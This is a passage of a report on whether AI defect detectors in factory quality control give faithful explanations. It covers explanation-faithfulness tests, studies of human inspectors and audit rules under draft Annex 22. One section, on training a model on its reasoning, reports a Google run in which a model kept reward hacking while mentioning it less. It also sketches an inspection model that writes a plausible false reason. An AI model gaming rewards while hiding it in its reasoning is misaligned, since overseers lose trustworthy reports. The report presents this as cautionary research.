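Another language model judged whether each explanation supported the system's verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. In a harder test, the team replaced the verdict with its opposite, left the video unchanged and let the system continue with an explanation. They counted how often the explanation supported the imposed verdict with evidence that fitted the video poorly.

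| System | Explanation supports the verdict | Defends the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier and explanation | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| One model, unchanged | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| One model, adjusted | 91.4% | 36.7% |

A second judge's figures were within one percentage point of these. The 43.2% is below the 50% agreement expected from two coin tosses, possibly because many of the separate explanations supported neither verdict. Any plant that adds a captioning model to an existing detector without passing on the detector's decision risks getting explanations that don't support that decision. Klymenko avoided this problem by giving the language model the decision and rejecting any text that named another cause.

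The last column makes the 78.2% less reassuring. If a model gives a supporting reason for nearly any verdict placed at the top of its answer, agreement between verdict and reason is only weak evidence that the reason is sound. In these experiments the verdict came first, so the reason written after it can't have influenced it. At best, both came from the same internal processing. Huang and colleagues say their results don't show that the explanations are complete accounts of what caused the decisions.

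A plant can repeat the test with its own model if the software lets users write the start of the answer. Staff would enter "No defect" for a housing with an obvious scratch and let the model continue. A continuation such as "the sealing face is smooth and undamaged" would show that the model adapts its description to the verdict.

Another easy check is to ask a model the same question in opposite forms. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed twelve vision-language models pairs of everyday photographs that differed in one detail, and asked separately whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o answered yes to both questions for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 16.5% and 37.5%. An inspection model could similarly answer yes both when asked whether a housing has a defect and when asked whether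 it is free of defects, in which case a person should inspect the part.

A low rate of contradictions is not necessarily good, because a model that passes every part never contradicts itself. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 23.0% on the easy pairs to 12.2% on the hard ones because it called 90.1% of the hard pairs identical.

### Repairing the defect that the reason names

Testing whether a verdict depended on the named defect requires changing the photograph and running the model again. As in the tests of heat maps, an area of the photograph can be replaced with the same area from a photograph of a good part, but here the stated reason determines which area to replace. The table shows the expected results for the nut with a scratch and glare, if the original answer was "defective: scratch, upper left".

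| Change to the photograph | If the verdict depends on the scratch | If the verdict depends on the glare |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the scratch | "No defect" | Still "defective" |
| Remove the glare | "Defective: scratch, upper left" | "No defect" |
| Replace the scratch with a dent | "Defective: dent, upper left" | Still "defective", whatever the reason |

Repairing the scratch tests whether the verdict depended on the place named in the stated reason. To test whether something unmentioned was responsible, a tester can remove the glare or change the background, the lighting or the position of the part. If one of these other changes reverses the verdict, the reason left out something that affected it.

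The tester uses the dent to check whether the word "scratch" is accurate. A model might call any dark line in the upper left a scratch. It would still pass the repair test, because the repair removes the line. To detect this, the tester can put a hair where the scratch was. If the model still answers "scratch", it was right about the place but couldn't tell a defect from dirt.

Testing one part proves little, so the tester needs many parts and a comparison. Suppose repairing the named area reverses 70 of 100 "defective" verdicts, while repairing an equally large area elsewhere reverses 5. The named areas clearly affected the verdicts. If the figures were 8 and 5, the stated reasons would have had almost nothing to do with the verdicts, even if they matched the real defects. Repairing one of a part's two defects may leave the verdict unchanged, so it helps to record the probability of "defective"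 as well. Clumsy repairs can also leave edges that the model classifies as a new defect, which would make it look as if the stated reason hadn't driven the verdict when it had.

Comparing the new reasons with the old ones by hand would be slow, but AnomalyJev's extractor could probably do it, since it reads only the text. Wang and colleagues tested it on 150 explanations and rewritten versions of them. It detected every change of defect type and 93.9% of changes of location. When only the wording changed, its output stayed the same in 92.7% of cases.

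If a model writes its reasoning before the verdict, a tester can also edit the reasoning, for example by changing "scratch" to "reflection", and let the model finish. If the model still concludes "defective", the verdict probably didn't depend on the edited sentence.

Of the three kinds of test, this one has hardly been run on factory images. Wang and colleagues compared explanations with annotations, and Yuan and colleagues collected ratings. Lee repaired defects in factory photographs and measured the effect on the verdict, but the model tested, Clef-flash, returns only probabilities, so there was no stated reason to test. MVTec AD has the photographs and outlines needed for such a test, which would mostly involve running a model several times per image. Until someone does this, a supplier who calls a model's stated reasons faithful has very little direct evidence for the claim.

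### Models that see a difference but describe it wrongly

SPD-Faith Bench shows why a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a true reason. For one part of the benchmark, Lv and colleagues recoloured, removed or moved objects to make 1,000 pairs of photographs with two to five differences each. They first asked a model how many differences there were, then told it that its answer was right and asked it to describe the differences.

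GLM-4.5V did best. It scored 92.5% for the number of differences, where finding two out of three counts as 67%, but only 58.3% of the differences it described matched a real one. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3% on the same two measures. Typical errors were naming the wrong colour or reporting that an object had moved when it had changed colour.

Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They checked the descriptions against the real differences, so the 58.3% measures correctness and doesn't show what the answers depended on. GPT-4o did the checking, and language-model judges have the weaknesses described above. The second question may have caused some of the errors, because a model that had counted one difference too many then had to invent one. An inspection model asked to "describe the defect" in a good part is in the same position.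 It is safer to ask first whether there is a defect, and to ask what it is only if the model says there is one.

Two other experiments in the paper do test dependence, using general benchmarks of questions about images. In one, Lv and colleagues covered random blocks of each image. Accuracy dropped only slightly even with up to 75% of the image hidden, which means many answers must have come from the question alone. In the other, they added hints to the question. An explicit hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of mathematical problems with diagrams by 36.4 percentage points, to 69.9%. In some examples, a model given the answer misread values from the picture and did faulty arithmetic to reach it.

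Inspection prompts can contain hints too, such as a box drawn by a detector or a note that the part came from the reject bin. The plant can run the same photographs with and without the note. If adding the note changes the verdict from "no defect" to "defective: scratch", and the stated reason is only the scratch, then it omits the note that changed the verdict.

### Training a model on how its reasons read

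Once explanations are easy to score, developers may want to use the score as a reward in training. A result from Google is a reason for caution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns points through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

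Over the course of the run, signs of reward hacking rose by 26%, while words related to it in the written reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before, which is the best evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the penalty as accidental and give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

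The run was small and did not involve inspecting parts, so the size of the effect may differ for an inspection model, but the same mechanism could operate there. Suppose a model flags scratched nuts because of glare and sometimes writes "bright patch, lower right". A reward for correct reasons would count that answer as an error. The model could improve its score by learning to use the scratch, which is what the developer wants. It could also keep using the glare and learn to write "scratch, upper left" on nuts that have one. Its stated reasons would be correct more often in both cases, but in the second the plant would lose the only sentence that revealed the model's reliance on glare.

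The reward in IAD-R1 carries less of this risk for the reasoning itself, because it does not depend on the content of the reasoning. The risk remains for the stated defect type and location, which still earn points. A developer who trains on such scores should therefore keep some photographs with repaired defects out of training and use them to test the finished model.

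## Whether explanations help human inspectors

A correct and faithful explanation is useful on the shop floor only if it helps inspectors decide better or faster. Researchers can test this by giving people the same parts and verdicts, with and without the explanation. Two teams have done this with factory tasks. Workers at a Siemens factory made far fewer errors with heat maps. In a simulated chocolate factory, people missed more faults when a highlight was in the wrong place.

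### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, recruited the whole available workforce of one shift at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Twenty-eight of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

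Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and the detector's quality score, which ran from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly good). A score below 90 was a warning. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
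| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per board | 5.01 | 4.88 | – |

In this factory task, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a companion experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, it raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points. However, the radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without.

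Workers who saw only the score did worse than the detector alone. With heat maps, 73.1% of the workers beat the detector, but their average lead over it was only 0.7 points.

The detector's success rates imply that it misclassified five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. A worker with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct classifications, compared with about 3 for a worker with the heat map. On the five misclassified boards, the two groups differed by about half a board per worker. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct classifications. The evidence that heat maps help inspectors catch a detector's mistakes is much weaker, because it rests on five photographs.

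The benefit did not require expertise, since people recruited online gained 6.3 points on the same task. But the experiment used only one kind of product and a very accurate detector, and the researchers did not vary whether the heat map marked the right place.

### Chocolate bars with misplaced highlights

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, varied whether an AI verdict came with an explanation. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. Participants looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, a message gave the verdict of a supposed AI system. In half of the trials with this system, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

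The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, which let them control each kind of error. The verdict was right for 80% of the moulds. In one-eighth of those cases, the verdict of "faulty" was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the fault.

One experiment used six kinds of fault, including air bubbles that were easy to see. The other used only fractures, which were the hardest to spot. The table gives the results for fractures.

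| System's output | Share of moulds | Errors, verdict only | Errors, with boxes | Time, verdict only | Time, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Fault found, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Good mould passed, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
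| Good mould flagged, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

Only the changes in error rate in the top two rows are statistically significant. Over all the trials, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The experiment with mixed faults had the same pattern but smaller effects. A correct box in that experiment lowered the error rate from 19.3% to 5.0%, and a misplaced one raised it from 17.2% to 27.4%.

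An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. When the box was in the wrong place, they searched the rest of the mould for a fracture for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box and 74.9% of trials with only the verdict. Most participants still searched to some extent when the box was wrong, and their search times varied along a continuous range.

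Over-reliance usually means accepting a system's verdict when it is wrong. Here the verdict was right, so participants who accepted it blindly would have answered correctly. Instead, they seem to have checked the marked bar, found it intact, and concluded that the system had raised a false alarm. They relied on the box as a full account of why the system had flagged the mould. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a right verdict can come with a wrong explanation, or may have saved themselves the effort of checking 80 other bars.

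Boxes on good moulds did no harm, probably because any mark on the chocolate was a fault and an intact bar was easy to recognise. Inspectors of the pump housing would have a harder job, because a box around a hair could lead them to mistake it for a scratch. The participants were also mostly students, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty.

### Why both results can hold

A highlight shortens the search and gives the inspector something specific to check, but it also draws attention away from unmarked areas. The benefit outweighs the harm when most highlights are in the right place, as they probably were at Siemens, where the detector caught 26 of the 28 defective boards.

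The chocolate results give a rough idea of how many misplaced highlights a plant can tolerate. For a fracture that the system has found, a correct box lowers the error rate by 30.8 points and a misplaced one raises it by 24.8. Both figures concern faulty moulds that people pass, so they can offset each other directly. If m is the share of these boxes that are in the wrong place, showing them reduces escapes as long as

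(1 − m) × 30.8 > m × 24.8

This holds for any m below about 55%. The real limit may be different, because people adjust to the system they work with. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on highlights that were usually right, and so made more errors on the rare occasions when the highlights were wrong. In a plant with very good heat maps, misplaced highlights should be rare, but each one may be more likely to lead to an escape.

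A study from medicine supports the idea that highlights capture attention. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) tracked doctors' eyes while software marked possible lesions on video of the bowel. In real-time use, 65.2% of the 817 false marks drew the doctor's gaze. The typical mark lasted about a quarter of a second, but attention stayed on it for about 1.1 seconds. The doctors still looked at nearly all the real lesions, so the study does not show that these distractions led to missed ones. But an inspector with five seconds per part would lose about a fifth of that time to a similar distraction.

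### Experiments with reasons in words

No published experiment appears to have measured whether inspectors judge parts more accurately when they are given a stated reason. In the closest study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people recruited online seven explanatory graphics, with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the graphics was a heat map of a circuit board from the Siemens research.

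On average, the texts raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the model by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction by 0.26 points. Understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. These ratings are self-reported, and Truss and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more defects or noticed a wrong verdict. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. The circuit board text also mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, a claim that might increase trust whether or not the reader understood the heat map.

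*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested actual decisions in medicine. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

Average accuracy over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked the written explanations best. They also believed the system with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although both made equally good suggestions.

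Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation. An inspector could likewise accept a wrong verdict because the accompanying note correctly describes a dark line on the sealing face. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. A plant can't count on this match because a vision-language model may generate a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

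*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept correct suggestions but less likely to reject incorrect ones, and novices over-relied on the AI more often than experts. If this carries over to factories, stated reasons would affect new inspectors most, helping them when the system is right and misleading them when it is wrong.

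### Line speed and rare defects

Text explanations also take time to read. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' experiment took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text and 36.0 seconds without any explanation. The difference of nearly seven seconds is more than the Siemens workers spent on a whole board. The text that Truss and colleagues showed with the circuit board is about 200 words long, which takes most people more than half a minute to read. On a fast line, a stated reason probably has to be as short as "scratch, upper left", and longer explanations belong at the station where a quality engineer reviews rejected parts.

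The Siemens and chocolate experiments both included time pressure, but neither compared a slow line with a fast one. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which a heavier workload made people check automated verdicts less. In their own harder experiment, participants more often decided without looking at the relevant areas, though still in a minority of cases.

Defects were unrealistically common in both experiments. Senoner and colleagues point out that 14% of their photographs showed a defect, which is more than inspectors normally see. On a line where one part in 200 is defective, an inspector who checks every part may stop searching carefully after hours without finding anything. Inspectors who see only flagged parts work in conditions closer to the experiments. In the earlier example, 36 of the 394 flagged parts were defective, or 9%. But the experiments lasted no more than about an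 hour per person, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts through months of heat maps that mostly mark harmless spots.

### What to show, and when

These results favour showing a heat map on flagged parts, next to a picture of a good part, as at Siemens. Before switching the heat map on, the plant should run labelled defective parts through the system and count how often the brightest area lies on the defect. If it often misses, showing only the verdict may be safer. Inspectors should also have a rule to search the rest of the part before releasing it if the highlighted spot looks sound. This rule is based on the errors in the chocolate experiments, but nobody has tested whether it would prevent them.

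Stated reasons should appear with the heat map, so the inspector can look at the place the words describe. The evidence for this pairing comes only from X-rays. Showing how certain the system is may also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), information about the system's certainty significantly improved people's ability to tell when to rely on it, while written and visual explanations did not. But the stated certainty must be well calibrated. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading medical images, the AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

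Another choice is whether inspectors judge the part before they see the system's output. The readers in that experiment first judged the plain image, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right, their final judgements were significantly more accurate than their first. Judging first also makes inspectors search the whole part before a highlight can narrow their attention, which might reduce the harm from misplaced highlights. No experiment on factory parts has compared the two orders.

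Recording inspectors' judgements both before and after they see the system's output also shows when they change a right answer to a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends keeping the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections. Suppose inspectors judge 200 parts and get 180 right at first. After seeing the output, they correct 12 errors but change 4 right answers to wrong ones, so they finish with 188 right. Comparing only the totals would show the gain of 8 but miss the 4 new errors.

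Judging every part twice would be too slow for most lines, but a plant could do it for expensive parts, or for one part in twenty. The sample has to include parts that the detector passed, because an inspector who receives only flagged parts already knows the detector's verdict.

### Measuring over-reliance with seeded errors

Real mistakes by a good detector are too rare to reveal how inspectors react to them. A plant can add, or seed, cases in which it knows both the right answer and what is wrong with the output:

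- a defective part that the detector passes;
- a good part that it flags, with the heat map on a harmless mark;
- a defective part that it flags, with the heat map in the wrong place;
- a defective part with a correct heat map, but with a stated reason that calls the scratch a hair.

The plant also needs a comparison, because inspectors miss some defects anyway. Müller and colleagues showed the same moulds to some participants with boxes and to others without, and every participant worked under both conditions. A plant could do the same by dividing its seeded cases into two comparable sets. One group of inspectors would see the first set with boxes and the second without, and another group would see the reverse.

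Suppose inspectors release 30 of 100 defective parts when the heat map is in the wrong place, and 12 of 100 when they see only the verdict. Misplaced heat maps then cause inspectors to release about 18 more of every 100 defective parts. The margin of error is about 11 parts, and somewhat more if a few inspectors make most of the errors. With only ten cases per condition, the result would be very weak evidence.

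The plant must then weight the harm from misplaced heat maps by how often they occur. Suppose that, per 100 defective parts the detector flags, correct heat maps reduce the number inspectors release from 12 to 4, while misplaced ones increase it by 18. If 2% of heat maps are misplaced, showing them prevents 0.98 × 8 = 7.84 releases and causes 0.02 × 18 = 0.36. Inspectors then release about 7.5 fewer defective parts per 100 flagged, so the heat maps are worth keeping.

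Seeded errors should be rare, since inspectors who see many of them will learn to distrust the system. On a line with 400 flagged parts a day, four seeded errors a day would make up 1% of the flagged parts, and collecting the 200 cases in the example would take 50 working days. Photographs are the safest way to seed errors where inspectors work from a screen. If the plant uses real defective parts, it has to track each one by serial number and remove it before shipping, whatever the inspector decides.

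How managers use the results also matters. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers could revise their answers after seeing recommendations from an AI system that was 85% accurate. The share of workers who did better than the AI was 24.7% when nobody else could see how much they relied on it, and 18.5% when a personnel specialist could. Inspectors who expect a manager to judge them on how often they follow the detector may similarly ignore its good advice so that they look independent. A plant is more likely to learn how inspectors normally work if it tells them that seeded cases exist, reports results for the whole group, and keeps those results out of individual performance reviews.

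## Auditing a detector for use in quality control

Before a detector starts passing and rejecting parts, someone at the plant has to approve it, and an auditor may later ask for the evidence. The most specific rules for that approval come from medicines manufacturing, where a camera might check filled vials for cracks, particles and missing stoppers. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, would add rules on artificial intelligence to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). A group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft in cooperation with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

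The draft is not in force and concerns only medicines, but a plant that makes pump housings could use most of it.

### What draft Annex 22 would require

Before testing begins, the plant would have to describe what the model is for and every common and rare variation in the images it will receive. It would divide these variations into subgroups, for example by production line, material, or type and severity of defect. An expert on the process would then set the acceptance criteria, still before any testing. These criteria can be stricter for cracked vials than for scratched ones.

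The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors catch 97% of cracked vials, a model that catches 95% fails. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. A plant that hasn't done so would have to test its inspectors before it could approve a detector.

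The test data must be independent of the training data. Developers should never have had access to the test data, and the plant should record when and how often it uses them. A vial photographed for training should normally not appear in the final test, even in a new photograph. Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests should confirm the labels. The draft discourages generated test data, which would presumably include photographs with artificial defects.

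During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where they apply. Someone then checks whether those features are relevant before the plant approves the results. The system also logs the model's confidence in each decision, and the plant should consider an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low.

After release, the plant has to decide whether to retest whenever the model, the process or the inspected objects change, such as when vials come from a new glass supplier, and document that decision. It also has to monitor the model's performance and watch for drift, in which new images gradually stop resembling the ones the plant approved the model for.

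The rule on features is incomplete because the draft includes no test of whether the recorded features influenced the decision. Lee's retrained attention map for Clef-flash marked defects accurately but had no measurable connection to the verdict. A reviewer working from the draft would probably have approved it.

### Language models and the June 2026 workshop

Draft Annex 22 calls for reasons but would bar the models that can put them into words from critical applications. It covers only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It therefore excludes generative AI and large language models, and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

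A detector that returns a probability is acceptable if the same photograph always gets the same probability. Developers can make a language model nearly as repeatable by having it always choose the most likely word, but the draft excludes language models by name. The draft doesn't define "language model", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a model like Clef-flash, which reads a question but writes no text.

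The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the draft calls for the features behind a decision, and a heat map can show those without a written explanation. The plant would lose notes such as "crack below the neck", which might save an inspector some time but could also mislead.

Drapeau raises two practical objections to using language models. A plant can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data of a model trained on much of the web, and it can't freeze a model that a vendor hosts and updates. The plant can largely avoid the first problem by photographing new parts after the model's release. To avoid the second, it needs its own copy of the model or a contract that fixes the version.

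The final annex may not keep the ban. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft. Industry associations had asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical uses if there were a robust framework for managing the risks. EMA discussed the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Experts presented their views on the first day, and the group drafting the annex reviewed them in private on the second.

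EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page announcing the workshop, lists the questions for the experts, including whether guardrails (checks placed around a model) can reliably prevent or catch invented data, and whether there are any critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. The open day therefore probably spent more time on arguments for allowing language models than on arguments against.

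EMA has not said what it will decide. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a consultation draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. According to Drapeau, the inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, so publication may slip into 2027. A medicines plant choosing a detector now should assume the ban could stay.

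### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act covers all industries, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which mostly exclude ordinary factory inspection. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system connected with regulated products such as machinery or lifts must meet two conditions to be classed as high-risk. It must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require third-party assessment.

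The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that a system has no safety function if it is intended solely for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". The draft guidelines add an exception for systems whose failure would endanger people, even if they are meant only to improve quality.

The guidelines describe a safety component as part of the regulated product. A camera that checks brake discs stays in the factory, so it is probably not a safety component of the car, although a missed crack could injure the driver. A camera that also stops a press when a hand comes too close is much more likely to be one. The guidelines are a draft and quote the definition from before the amendment, so a plant with a borderline case needs legal advice.

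According to the European Parliament, the duties for AI systems built into products as safety components start on 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for machines will move into separate machinery legislation.

### Are error rates enough?

Draft Annex 22 would require both a test of outcomes and a review of features, and a plant with a good test set might reasonably object to the review. If a detector catches all 3,000 cracked vials in a test set that covers every line and season, it hardly matters whether it reacted to the crack or to something that always accompanies one. The review also depends on somebody's opinion of a heat map, which may not accurately show what the detector reacted to.

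However, an error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. Parts collected in one month are photographed with the same lamp and lens, and may come from the same supplier. The first test of D2Neighbors gave no sign that the detector would miss far more defects after a change in image resizing, but an analysis of what raised its scores did.

The plant should therefore use error rates to decide whether to approve the detector, and use the feature review mainly to decide what else to test. If the heat maps highlight the background, the auditor can photograph the same parts against a different background and count the errors again. If the error rates stayed the same, the background would be doing little harm. If they rise, the plant has a much better reason to reject the detector than the heat maps alone.

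Sometimes nobody can reproduce the change that matters, such as five years of wear on a mould. If a missed defect could also injure someone, a detector that relies on irrelevant features should fail for that reason alone. The plant can skip the review for bottle caps. The draft allows for these differences because it makes the review depend on risk.

### Listing defects and sizing the test set

The audit below puts these demands into working order. The table shows what a detector that outputs only scores can contribute to each step.

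| Step | What the scores supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the defects that matter | Nothing | Specification, past rejects, complaints |
| Test on labelled parts | Escape and false-reject rates | Whether the defects caused the flags |
| Test repeatability and agreement | Spread of scores, agreement on verdicts | Agreement on the type and place of the defect |
| Review explanations | Scores for edited photographs | A faithful heat map or contributions |
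| Set the band sent to people | Which parts are close to the threshold | Where the inspector should look |
| Monitor after release | Changes in scores and error rates | The cause of a change |

The list of defects comes from the drawing, past rejects and customer complaints. Each defect needs a maximum acceptable escape rate, perhaps 1% for a scratch across a pump housing's sealing face and 5% for a scratch slightly deeper than allowed on an outer surface. The list should also include harmless variations, such as hairs and dried coolant. If all the good parts in the test are spotless, the false-reject rate will be lower in the test than in production.

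The escape rate determines how many defective parts the test needs. If the true rate is p, the chance that the detector catches all of n defective parts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has an escape rate of 1%, the probability that it catches all 300 defective parts in a test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and the probability is lower still for higher escape rates. If no parts escape, the plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 1%. For a test of n defective parts with no escapes, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is about 3/n.

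One escape among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the plant would need about 3,000 defective parts and no escapes. Few plants have that many, so a product with such a strict requirement probably needs a second, independent check.

The limit applies only to the mix of defects in the test. If 290 of the 300 parts have scratches and 10 have cracks, catching all 10 cracks shows only that the escape rate for cracks is below about 26%. Each type of serious defect needs its own sample, which is the practical reason for the draft's subgroups.

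The defective parts must come from an inspection that did not involve the detector. If the plant collects them from the detector's own reject bin, the test will contain almost no defects that the detector misses. If one part in 200 is defective, finding 300 different defective parts, rather than taking 300 photographs of 30 parts, means inspecting about 60,000 parts without the detector.

The plant should fix the threshold before the test. If the detector fails and the developer adjusts it until it passes on the same parts, the formula no longer holds. An auditor who finds that the plant has used a test set several times should ask for the earlier results and whether the developer adjusted the detector after seeing them.

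To compare the detector with the process it replaces, inspectors judge the same parts at their normal speed. Suppose they miss 12 of the 300 and the detector misses 9, with 4 parts missed by both. The detector catches 8 parts that the inspectors miss, and the inspectors catch 5 that it misses. If both were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the detector would occur about 29% of the time, so the test doesn't show that the detector is better. The five parts that only the detector missed need a closer look, because if they are all cracks, the detector may be worse at catching the defects that matter most.

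### Repeatability and agreement with inspectors

Quality engineers check gauges and inspectors with measurement system analysis, a set of methods standard in the car industry. They test repeatability by having the same person judge the same part several times, and reproducibility by having different people judge it. In a common design for accept-or-reject decisions, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times, without knowing which parts they have seen before.

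A detector can take the place of one inspector. To check how consistent its scores are, somebody has to take the part off the line, put it back and photograph it again, preferably on different shifts and with every camera the plant uses. Running the same stored photograph through the detector twice is not enough, because most detectors will return exactly the same score.

If a housing scores 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.7 in five such runs, a detector with a threshold of 2 flags it twice and passes it three times. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.2, so any part within a few tenths of the threshold could get either verdict. The sample should include many such borderline parts, because nearly any detector gives consistent verdicts on obvious defects such as a hole.

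Agreement between two judges is usually given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an inspector and the detector judge the same 100 parts. Both reject 40, both accept 45, only the detector rejects 10, and only the inspector rejects 5, so they agree on 85%. The detector rejects 50% of the parts and the inspector 45%, so they would agree on 50% by chance alone (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Under a car industry guideline, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.40 are poor.

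A kappa of 0.70 could be the most that can be expected. If two experienced inspectors also reach only 0.70 with each other, the detector agrees with them as well as a colleague would, and the plant should first clarify its criteria. Agreement also doesn't prove correctness. When the detector and the inspector disagree about a scratch, the plant should measure it with a depth gauge to determine which is right.

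If the system gives locations or reasons, the auditor can also compare these with the inspector's. When an inspector rejects a housing for a scratch and the detector rejects it for a reflection, they agree only by accident.

### Reviewing explanations on right and wrong decisions

The review should cover every escape and false reject in the test, and a random sample of the parts that the detector flagged correctly, because a detector that reacts to the wrong thing can still be right most of the time. The auditor first needs evidence that the explanations are faithful, such as a replacement test on the plant's own photographs. A reviewer then marks the defect on each photograph before seeing the heat map, because afterwards the reviewer could easily find a reason for almost any bright spot.

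The map can help the plant choose a remedy for an escape. If the defect is the brightest area but the score is just below the threshold, lowering the threshold may help. If the defect is as dark as its surroundings, no sensible threshold will catch it, and the plant needs different lighting or a different detector. For a false reject, the map may highlight dried coolant, which the plant can wash off before inspection.

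The 3/n rule also applies here. If the bright area lies on the defect in all 60 correct flags that the reviewer examines, up to about 5% of correct flags could still have another cause. Written reasons need the separate tests of whether they are true, whether they agree with the verdict and whether they influenced it.

If a detector gives only a score, the auditor can edit the defect out of a photograph and see whether the score falls. The plant should keep these edited photographs separate from the ones it uses to measure error rates, particularly in a medicines plant, where draft Annex 22 would require a full justification for generated test data.

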